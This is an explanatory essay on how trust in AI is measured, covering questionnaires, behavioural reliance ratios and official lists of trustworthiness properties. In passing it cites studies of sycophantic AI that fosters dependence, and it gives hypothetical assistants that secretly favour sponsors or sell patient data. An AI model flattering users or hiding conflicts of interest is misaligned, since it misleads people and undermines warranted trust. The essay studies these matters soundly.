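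Those who see distrust as a separate attitude describe it as an active expectation of harm, so a person can lack trust without feeling distrust. Data on emotions from Scharowski and colleagues give this view some support. Positive feelings correlated with trust at 0.41 but with distrust at only −0.17, while negative feelings were more closely related to distrust. Someone who has never used a chatbot has little basis for either attitude. On the Jian scale, a newcomer who answers "not at all" to all 12 items scores 3.5 once the five distrust items are reversed, close to the midpoint of 4. An experienced user with mixed results could easily get the same score.

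The second factor might, however, come from the wording. All the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. That could make the negative items group together even if trust and distrust were opposites, as both research teams acknowledge. Researchers could test this by adding negatively worded trust items, such as "I am not confident in the AI". If answers to these grouped with the other trust items, wording would be a less likely explanation.

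Similar doubts apply to a national survey in China. *Beyond Risk Reduction* reports that an item about the competence of automated technology barely correlated with a reverse-scored item about wariness, although the scale's designers meant both to measure competence. Perhaps people were wary of machines they thought competent, or perhaps the reversed wording confused them.

Examples of people who trust and distrust an AI at once are also ambiguous, because the trust and distrust may concern different tasks. Scharowski and colleagues imagine someone who uses a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. This person has high trust in the chatbot for one task and low trust in it for another, which a single scale for each task would capture. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, had annotators label Reddit posts as expressing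 trust, distrust, both or neither. One post labeled "both" praises ChatGPT for translating and producing text, but warns of errors when it lacks context.

The case of the newcomer is therefore a better reason to report trust and distrust separately. Even if the two are opposites, a middling average could come from someone who knows little about the system or from someone who has had mixed experiences with it. Researchers still combine them. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, for example, includes three reverse-scored items about risk and caution in its trust total.

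### Performance trust and moral trust

Other researchers divide trust by what people believe about the machine. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, present a scale of 20 items in five groups. Performance trust combines ratings of how reliable and competent a robot is, and moral trust combines ratings of how ethical, transparent and benevolent it is. The groups come from a study in which people sorted trust-related words into bins. About three quarters of the participants used four to six bins, even though using fewer would have been less work.

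This evidence is also about words, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a scale validated in this way may not work when people interact with a real robot. One experiment with a robot does suggest that the distinction matters in practice. According to *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), participants' ratings of the robot's reliability and competence fell during an interaction, while their ratings of its benevolence rose. These changes would partly cancel out in an overall average.

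It is less clear that people distinguish between moral qualities in a machine. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their* (2026) describes an 11-item scale based on competence, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer and colleagues thought could vary independently. Ratings of benevolence and integrity had an estimated correlation of 0.966, so the researchers merged them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust". Perhaps people have too little evidence about an AI's motives to judge its benevolence and integrity separately.

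The fit statistics would not have revealed the problem, because a three-factor model fitted about as well as a two-factor one (CFIs of 0.957 and 0.955). *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI on* reports that a three-factor model of competence, benevolence and integrity fits adolescents' answers well, but a good fit therefore doesn't establish that the adolescents distinguished benevolence from integrity.

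Moral items can at least provide the kind of evidence that goodwill theories of trust require. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated whether an AI model "has goodwill" and "is genuine", as well as whether it is dependable. Even if Ryan is right that such trust is misplaced, the ratings could show how common it is, though not how much the model influences people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the AI without changing how much it influenced them.

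### Scales for generative AI

Chatbots hold conversations, so researchers have begun to ask about feelings as well as performance and morals. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and Golino, 2025) validated a six-item scale with 1,000 US respondents and found two factors. These are based on an older distinction between cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) reports the same two factors in a longer scale. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) instead uses a single factor, measured by ratings of how believable, accurate, trustworthy, biased and complete an answer is.

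Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the most elaborate of these scales in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They collected 72 items from earlier scales, interviews and focus groups, and gave them to 1,546 people in China and the United States. After an exploratory analysis, they kept 22 items with four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. This model fitted well when they tested it on another 1,426 people (CFI 0.956, RMSEA 0.055).

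| Scale | Items | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale, as tested by Scharowski and colleagues | 12 | Trust; distrust |
| Malle and Ullman | 20 | Reliable; competent; ethical; transparent; benevolent |
| *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their* | 11 | Human-like trust; functionality trust |
| *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* | 27 | Cognitive trust; affective trust |
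| De Duro and colleagues | 6 | Cognitive trust; affective trust |
| *Human Trust in AI Search* | 5 | Trust |
| Sun and colleagues | 22 | Affective trust; competence trust; benevolence and integrity; perceived risk |

These results don't contradict one another, because a factor analysis can only group answers to the questions that researchers chose to ask. Sun and colleagues could not have found affective trust without statements such as "AI is my close friend" and "I feel that the AI is a part of me". It is debatable whether such statements belong in a trust scale, since people can be deeply attached to a friend they would never trust with money. Surveying more people would not settle this, because it depends on what trust is.

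Researchers also have to decide what to call a factor. Sun and colleagues call one of their factors perceived risk and say that it reflects distrust. Four of its five items come almost word for word from the distrust items in the Jian scale. But Mayer and colleagues treat perceived risk as something separate that a trustor weighs against trust.

### Trust or the reasons for it?

"The system is reliable" is a claim about the system, whereas "I can trust the system" is closer to a report of the respondent's own attitude. For Mayer and colleagues, the first expresses perceived trustworthiness, which is a cause of trust. Scharowski and colleagues accordingly criticize some questionnaires for measuring trustworthiness instead of trust. The instructions for an early version of Malle and Ullman's scale are ambiguous on this point. Ullman and Malle (2019) write in *MDMT* that one can trust an agent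 "because" it is reliable, capable, ethical or sincere, which suggests that these qualities are reasons for trust, but they also call them dimensions of trust.

People answer such items in much the same way as direct questions about trust. This is the best argument for including them, but it doesn't show that they measure trust, because causes correlate with their effects. McGrath and colleagues picked "I can trust the AI assistant", "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable" as the strongest items in the Jian scale, and together these had an alpha of 0.97. The reliability item could correlate with the other two because it measures a cause of trust.

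On the Jian scale, "I am familiar with the system" correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system". This makes sense because someone can be very familiar with a system they know to be bad. Other questionnaires still include similar items, such as "I already know similar systems" in Körber's 19-item scale, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025).

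In one experiment, people's beliefs about AI and their willingness to act on its advice changed in the same direction but were not equal. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 500 people about using AI for health information. Its 11 items covered beliefs about the AI and willingness to rely on it, share information with it and follow its advice. People who had read detailed material about the risks averaged 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only a standard disclaimer, and they scored lower on all four subscales. Overall, scores were higher for beliefs than for willingness to act. Part of that gap may come from the wording, since "I can always rely on them in a tough health situation" is much harder to agree with than "They are effective in providing health information".

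A cleaner test would keep the AI's record the same and change who is legally liable for its errors. If doctors still rated the assistant as reliable but became less willing to depend on it, the two kinds of item would be measuring different things. Researchers would still have to choose between Mayer and colleagues' definition and Lee and See's to decide which kind measured trust.

Researchers don't have to settle this before collecting data. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence across* (2026) keeps ratings of trustworthiness, general trust and intended reuse separate, and warns against treating an effect on one as a change in "trust as a whole".

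### Same average, opposite opinions

Suppose two doctors rate the diagnostic assistant from 0 to 7 on the four qualities in the early version of Malle and Ullman's scale.

| | Reliable | Capable | Sincere | Ethical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Amin | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dr Brandt | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Dr Amin thinks the assistant works but suspects it of serving someone else's interests. Dr Brandt thinks it is honest but bad at medicine. A hospital that saw only their average questionnaire scores would conclude that they trust it equally, and would not know how to address either doctor's doubts. Publishing good results from an accuracy test might reassure Dr Brandt, but Dr Amin already believes the assistant is accurate. Dr Amin might accept its diagnoses but refuse to enter a patient's private notes, while Dr Brandt might do the opposite.

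The average also doesn't show which doctor is right. If the assistant is accurate but its makers secretly sell patient data, Dr Amin is right on both points and Dr Brandt is wrong on both. If a later update makes the assistant friendlier but less accurate, their ratings could change a lot while both averages stay at 4.

Many real respondents also have uneven profiles, though less extreme than the doctors'. Sun and colleagues sorted their second sample into six groups. About 6% had high confidence in AI's competence and integrity but felt no emotional closeness to it. Another 3.7%, or about 50 people, scored high on every kind of trust and also on perceived risk. But more than half had high trust of every kind and low perceived risk, so an average would lose much less information about them.

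### The case for a short score

Long questionnaires also have drawbacks. *Beyond Risk Reduction* used a six-item form because people give worse answers, or none, when a national survey is too long. In an experiment, stopping to answer 12 questions can change the interaction that researchers want to study. To track how trust develops over a week of work with an AI, they need a measure short enough for people to answer many times.

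McGrath and colleagues therefore tested the three strongest items of the Jian scale on their own. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, participants read about an AI assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan, either well or badly. Some then answered the full scale and others the short one. Both forms distinguished the good assistant from the bad one. The short form did so even when the bad assistant's fault was secretly favouring sponsors' plans, although none of the three items mentions integrity. Average scores were 2.92 for that assistant and 5.30 for the honest one.

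The short score also predicted whether people intended to follow the assistant's recommendations. Combined with age, education and a few other factors, it accounted for 85% to 88% of the variation in intentions, compared with 76% to 80% for the full scale. These figures are high partly because people answered "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" in the same sitting about the same story. McGrath and colleagues agree that the scale still needs testing against actual behaviour.

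Studies are also easier to compare when they use a short standard scale instead of questions each team invents, provided they all use the same form. Scores can differ between the short and full forms. The assistant that had recommended a phone plan with poor reception scored 2.66 on the short form and 3.45 on the full one, probably because participants thought it incompetent but not deceptive, so the reversed distrust items raised the average on the full form. The gap was much smaller when the assistant had hidden its sponsors.

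Scores from even a single questionnaire are hard to interpret. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, and whether the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 5 to 6. They also doubt that a given score means the same thing when a passenger in a driverless car risks being late as when the passenger risks being killed. A hospital could reasonably use a three-question form to find out whether its doctors' trust in an AI system fell after an update, but it would need other evidence to decide whether a score of 5 was too low or too high.

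## Trust as behaviour, measured by what people do

To find out whether its doctors catch an AI assistant's mistakes, a hospital has to look at their decisions, because an average trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't show this. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* sorts measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Behavioural measures record quite different things, and range from a count of how often people agree with an AI to games played for money.

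### What each measure records

The agreement rate is the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's advice. The clinic's figure of nine times in ten is an agreement rate, so it includes every case in which the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis alone. The switching rate excludes those cases because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

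When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, the AI predicts 10, and the doctor settles on 7. Researchers describe this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

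People delegate when they hand over a decision before seeing what the AI will do with it, as when a doctor lets the AI sort incoming scans without review. Delegating is closer to Mayer and colleagues' idea of being vulnerable than accepting the AI's diagnosis after reading and thinking about it.

In the trust game, which comes from experimental economics, one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. The experimenter usually multiplies the money on the way, so both players gain if the receiver is fair. The amount sent is used to measure trust. Some researchers now put an AI in the receiver's place, but Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. Someone who sends an AI $8 out of $10 may just be guessing how the experimenters programmed it.

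According to Everett and colleagues, when people revise a judgement after reading an AI's advice, some researchers call it trusting behaviour and others call it persuasion. The difference matters because a person can find an argument convincing without relying on whoever made it.

### Answering before and after the advice

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They usually ask the person for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask again.

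Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

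The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice match, because nobody can tell whether a person in that position relied on the AI or on themselves. In the other four, a person can make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means starting out right and switching to wrong advice. Under-reliance means starting out wrong and sticking to that answer despite right advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, and two ratios measure how often people manage it:

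relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong

Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which means that people switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. They seem to have mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised, although Schemmer and colleagues take the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. This suggests slightly better judgement, but the rise in relative AI reliance was at the edge of statistical significance.

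### Two doctors with the same agreement rate

Suppose Dr Costa and Dr Dahl each classify the same 100 moles as benign or malignant, with help from an AI assistant that classifies 80 of them correctly. Before seeing the advice, each doctor classifies 70 correctly. In 60 cases the doctor and the assistant are both right, and in 10 they are both wrong. That leaves 20 cases where only the assistant is right and 10 where only the doctor is. Neither doctor changes an answer that the assistant agrees with.

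Each doctor switches to the assistant's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Dr Costa switches 18 times when the assistant is right and twice when it is wrong, while Dr Dahl switches 10 times in each case.

| | Dr Costa | Dr Dahl |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 78 | 70 |
| Right advice rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 90/100 = 90% | 90/100 = 90% |
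| Switching rate | 20/30 = 67% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | 18/20 = 90% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8/10 = 80% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Final accuracy | 86% | 70% |

A clinic that recorded only agreement would see no difference between the two doctors, who both follow the advice nine times in ten. But with the advice, Dr Costa is more accurate than either the assistant or Dr Costa alone, while Dr Dahl gains nothing, correcting 10 mistakes and making 10 new ones. Accepting all the advice would have raised Dr Dahl's accuracy to 80%.

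Schemmer and colleagues' ratios are also harder to inflate than the agreement rate. An assistant that copied each doctor's first guess would not raise them, because they count only cases where the assistant's advice differs from that guess. Making the assistant sound more confident might raise relative AI reliance, but relative self-reliance would fall if doctors also accepted more of its wrong advice.

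However, these ratios need more data than a clinic normally has. Doctors would have to record their own diagnosis before seeing the assistant's, and someone would later have to establish which diagnosis was right. Asking for a first answer might also change doctors' behaviour, since people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance by comparing people's decisions with the correct answers. They found three competing views in these studies.

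Ten studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, on which people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which is that of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two take the dominance view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. The same events can get very different labels:

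| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

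Dr Costa accepted 12 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, so the traditional view gives an over-reliance rate of 60%. The appropriateness view includes only the 10 cases in which Dr Costa began with the right answer. Dr Costa accepted the wrong advice in 2 of these, so the rate is 20%. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to withdraw the assistant, because Dr Costa would have made 10 of the 12 mistakes without it. "Beneficial over-reliance" is an unfortunate name for correcting a mistake with the AI's help, since over-reliance is an error on both other views.

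Schemmer and colleagues also set how high the ratios must be. They call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Dr Costa passes this test and Dr Dahl fails it. Nobody could pass it with an AI that was never wrong, even though following that AI every time would be right. Schemmer and colleagues themselves say that when an AI's errors have no detectable pattern, people should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are, and never if it is less so. Their test suits an AI whose mistakes a person can learn to spot, and it gets harder to pass as AI systems improve.

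Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers should measure reliance separately from trust. People may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them, and others may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. Trust is also a general impression, while researchers can check reliance one decision at a time. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. For example, Dr Costa and Dr Dahl could easily give identical answers to a questionnaire, and those answers wouldn't show whether each doctor relies on the AI appropriately. Their agreement rate, which is also the same, wouldn't show this either, which is why Raees and Papangelis also want to separate appropriate reliance from mere reliance.

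This argument is mostly conceptual. The review counts which metrics researchers use but doesn't test how well trust scores predict behaviour. The evidence is also narrow, because 20 of the 22 studies recruited people without relevant expertise and seven used simulated AI systems. Every measure of appropriate reliance also needs a correct answer to compare decisions with. Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often has no correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice.

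### Calibrated trust can still lead to mistakes

Appropriate reliance is about decisions, whereas calibration, the match between trust and trustworthiness, is about attitudes. Benk and colleagues explain that to check calibration, researchers have to choose a task for the AI, measure how well the AI does it and how much people trust the AI to do it, and then compare the two measurements.

Comparing people's trust in an AI with its accuracy is difficult because the two are usually measured in different units. Nobody knows whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 matches an accuracy of 80%. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how often they expect the AI to be right, but that measures only a belief about accuracy.

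Dr Costa and Dr Dahl could both correctly estimate that the assistant is right 80% of the time. Their trust would be calibrated in this sense, but Dr Dahl would still accept all the wrong advice. Dr Dahl needs a way to tell which fifth of the advice is wrong. Conversely, a doctor who badly underestimated the assistant could avoid all of its mistakes by checking each diagnosis carefully.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong, which is what developers often hope explanations will do. If most advice is right, people who simply accept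 more of it will score better on the overall rate.

### How closely actions follow attitudes

Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust*, hold that trust largely determines reliance, though other factors matter too. The automation studies that Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed in *The relationship of trust and dependence* suggest a looser connection, since the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average.

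*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link, a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. One would expect a stronger link here, because self-reported reliance is closer to the behaviour than a general attitude of trust is.

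Low correlations between reported trust and behaviour don't prove that trust has little effect. Benk and colleagues note that researchers typically give each person a questionnaire once per session but record behaviour at every decision, so a single general score has to predict many specific choices. If everyone in a study follows nearly all the advice, there is also little variation in behaviour for trust to explain. And even if trust correlates weakly with reliance across people, a person might still rely on the AI much less if they lost trust in it.

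Everett and colleagues say that much research has found people who report trusting an AI system but don't use it. The hotel-review experiment provides a milder example. Participants without highlighting rated their trust in the AI at 4.45 out of 7 on average, yet when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice less than a third of the time. This is weak evidence of a conflict, since 4.45 is only slightly above the midpoint and half of the advice was wrong. The effect of highlighting is stronger evidence. Participants who saw it took correct advice about nine percentage points more often, but their average trust rating was almost the same, at 4.40, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change.

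### Following an adviser one trusts less

The opposite gap appears in research on moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 189 people in the UK about six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. Some participants read only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. Participants then used a 100-point slider to indicate what the person should do.

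People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The researchers found no sign that it mattered whether the advice was said to come from an AI or a philosopher, though with 189 participants the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also rated the philosopher as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but not when it was selfish. The AI's lower ratings don't necessarily mean that participants distrusted it.

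A second experiment came closer to real distrust. Landes and colleagues had 490 people answer a dilemma, try out a chatbot called AdviceAI, read its advice on the dilemma and answer again. The researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless for some participants. When one of them asked how to handle teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a quality scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's advice −33.4 and the useful version's 38.0. Both versions then presented the same prewritten advice on the dilemma, and the researchers found no difference in how far it moved people's answers.

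People who had used the useless version had good reason to distrust it, but they may have followed its final advice because they noticed that this advice was better. After reading the advice, they raised their rating of its quality to about zero, and people can recognise a good argument even from an adviser they think poorly of. A third experiment tested that explanation by giving people a recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI one response at a time, as long as the advice seems good enough. If so, people are relying on the AI, but not because of its record.

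The pattern also appears outside Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports on 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when that advice appealed to duties rather than to the best overall outcome.

### Why attitudes and actions come apart

Trust is only one factor in whether people rely on a machine. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists others, including the machine's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's previous experience with the machine.

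People may avoid a system they trust because the risk seems too great, as in Mayer and colleagues' model. Everett and colleagues add that people may also avoid it because new technology makes them anxious. High stakes can also make people check more carefully. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when it would matter little, as with misjudging the mood of a tweet.

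Checking also takes effort. A doctor with 40 scans left at the end of a shift may accept advice that they would have questioned in the morning, without trusting the assistant any more than they did then. Lack of expertise can have a similar effect, since people tend to rely more on AI when they know little about a task, especially a complex one. By contrast, a specialist may think highly of the assistant but rarely follow its advice, because they think even more highly of their own judgement.

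Sometimes people rely on a system because they have no better option. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice available. If a hospital replaced its second human reader with an AI, a doctor who wanted a second opinion would have to take the AI's or do without.

Social pressure may also lead people to follow an AI. Everett and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which people conformed to AI avatars' moral judgements much as they conform to other people's. In a hospital, the pressure is more likely to come from managers and lawyers, since a doctor who followed the assistant's wrong advice can share the blame. Everett and colleagues also warn that people may rely too much on AI when they want less responsibility.

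### Is behaviour the better measure?

One response to the gap is to stop asking people about trust and measure only what they do. When a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, the patient suffers regardless of what the doctor wrote on a questionnaire. Behaviour is also directly observable, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, while questionnaires depend on people knowing their own attitudes and reporting them honestly. A hospital that wants to prevent errors would learn more from relative self-reliance and final accuracy than from any trust score.

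The argument is weaker for the experiments researchers actually run. In the hotel-review study, participants earned 12 cents for each right answer, or at most €1.92 for all 16. In the studies of moral advice, participants moved a slider to show what someone else should do, which is as much an opinion as a questionnaire answer.

A more serious problem is that people may use a system only because they have to. If a hospital required its doctors to follow the assistant, the agreement rate would be 100% whether they admired it or thought it was dangerous. The rate would therefore not measure willingness, which is what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust. The hospital would still need to record what happened to patients, because forced reliance on a bad system harms them as much as willing reliance does.

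Researchers could try to count only free choices by letting doctors switch the assistant off, offering them an equally quick human second opinion, and seeing who keeps using the AI. Continued use would then be much better evidence of trust than agreement under a mandate. Still, a doctor who is officially free to ignore the assistant may be too rushed to do without it. Researchers would probably have to ask that doctor whether they follow the advice out of trust or for lack of time.

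## Trustworthiness as a list of system properties

Questionnaires and clinic records describe the doctor, so a hospital has to examine the assistant itself to find out whether the doctor's trust is well-grounded. Governments and standards bodies usually start by listing the properties that a trustworthy system should have, so that someone can test for each one. A company can't raise its system's accuracy score through marketing, but somebody still has to decide which properties go on the list and what counts as passing.

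### Three official lists

In 2019, an independent expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The US agency NIST names seven characteristics in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework that advises organisations on managing the risks of AI. Several of these are pairs, such as "secure and resilient". The equation that NIST had drafted earlier used nine characteristics. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give 15 examples of characteristics in *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general.

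| Property | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Part of technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Accuracy; reliability; quality |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Safety |
| Robustness and security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient; robustness is part of valid and reliable | Robustness; resilience; security |
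| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Part of safe | Controllability |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Not listed |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Not listed |
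| Benefit to society and the environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Not listed | Not listed |
| Other | None | None | Authenticity; availability; integrity; usability |

The first seven properties appear in some form on all three lists. Fairness is the most surprising omission from the ISO/IEC examples. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reviews of AI guidelines, and nine of those reviews listed fairness or justice among the main principles they found. However, the ISO/IEC vocabulary covers all information technology, and engineers were writing standards for availability and security long before algorithmic bias became a common concern.

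All three lists were still current in late 2026, but none of them is binding. The European Union has since passed a binding law, the AI Act, but *Recital 27* in its preamble describes the expert group's seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. NIST also intends its framework for voluntary use and is revising it, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework*. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure. ISO and IEC finished reviewing their vocabulary in December 2025 and kept it in force. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reports that their working group on trustworthiness is drafting a broader standard on the concept and has decided to set up a subgroup to look for gaps between the vocabularies of its projects.

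### Meeting expectations

ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", rather than by their list of examples, and add that different characteristics matter in different sectors. If patients expect an assistant to be fair, an unfair one does not meet this definition, even though fairness isn't among the 15 examples.

This definition discourages companies from deceiving doctors by overselling an assistant. Overselling may well earn the assistant higher trust scores, but it also raises doctors' expectations, which the assistant is then less likely to meet. The requirement that someone can verify the result also helps, because it rules out relying on the company's word.

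The company could, however, make its assistant trustworthy by lowering expectations. If the company warned everyone that the assistant was right only half the time, and tests confirmed this, the assistant would meet expectations about its accuracy but be useless for diagnosis. Stakeholders can also expect incompatible things. Hospital managers may want the assistant to shorten appointments, while patients may want doctors to take as long as they need. The assistant can't fully satisfy both, and the definition gives no rule for deciding between them.

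### The same word for different properties

The lists agree less than the table suggests, because they use some of the same words in different senses. Even ISO and IEC's own documents differ. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, from one of their AI groups, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, lists the definitions side by side and has two or more entries for many terms.

| Word | Narrower or weaker meaning | Another meaning | An assistant that fits only the first |
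|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can get information about the system and its outputs (NIST) | The system is also explainable, and people know they are dealing with an AI (AI Act) | The company publishes its training data, but nobody can tell why it called a mole malignant |
| Robustness | The system keeps performing in "a variety of circumstances" (NIST) | It keeps performing in "any circumstances" (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3) | It copes with blurred scans but not with every possible fault |
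| Accountability | Actions can be traced to whoever or whatever performed them (ISO/IEC) | A person or organisation has to answer for them (ISO/IEC) | It logs every diagnosis, but nobody has to answer for the wrong ones |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the data without permission (ISO/IEC) | The trustee keeps to principles the trustor accepts (Mayer and colleagues) | Its files are intact, but it favours a sponsor's drugs |

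NIST took its definition of robustness from the ISO/IEC vocabulary on trustworthiness. A stricter definition comes from an ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology, published the same year. No real system would meet the stricter definition, so an auditor who took it literally would have to fail every system.

Explainability has a similar problem. For NIST, an explainable system shows *how* it reached a decision, and an interpretable one shows *why*. In the ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology, explainability answers "Why?". Suppose a program reports that the assistant labelled a mole as melanoma because the mole was wide and asymmetrical. A hospital using the ISO/IEC definition might record this as evidence of explainability, and a hospital using NIST's definitions might record it as evidence of interpretability. If each property is scored separately, the same program would raise a different score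 at each hospital.

The Jian questionnaire's item about integrity concerns something like honour. A security test for integrity measures something unrelated, so there is no reason to expect a system's test results to match its users' answers to that item.

Accountability in the second sense isn't a property of the assistant. Ryan and Hatherley argued that an AI can't deserve blame, and if they are right, only the company, the hospital or the doctor can answer for a misdiagnosis. Two hospitals could use identical copies of the assistant while only one has a procedure for compensating patients. NIST partly acknowledges this by noting that accountability and transparency also depend on a system's external setting.

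### How a property becomes a score

Researchers measure a property by choosing tasks that are supposed to reveal it and a rule for scoring the results. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications to collect ways of evaluating AI against the seven EU requirements. They found established metrics for fairness, but mostly offer starting points for measuring the other six.

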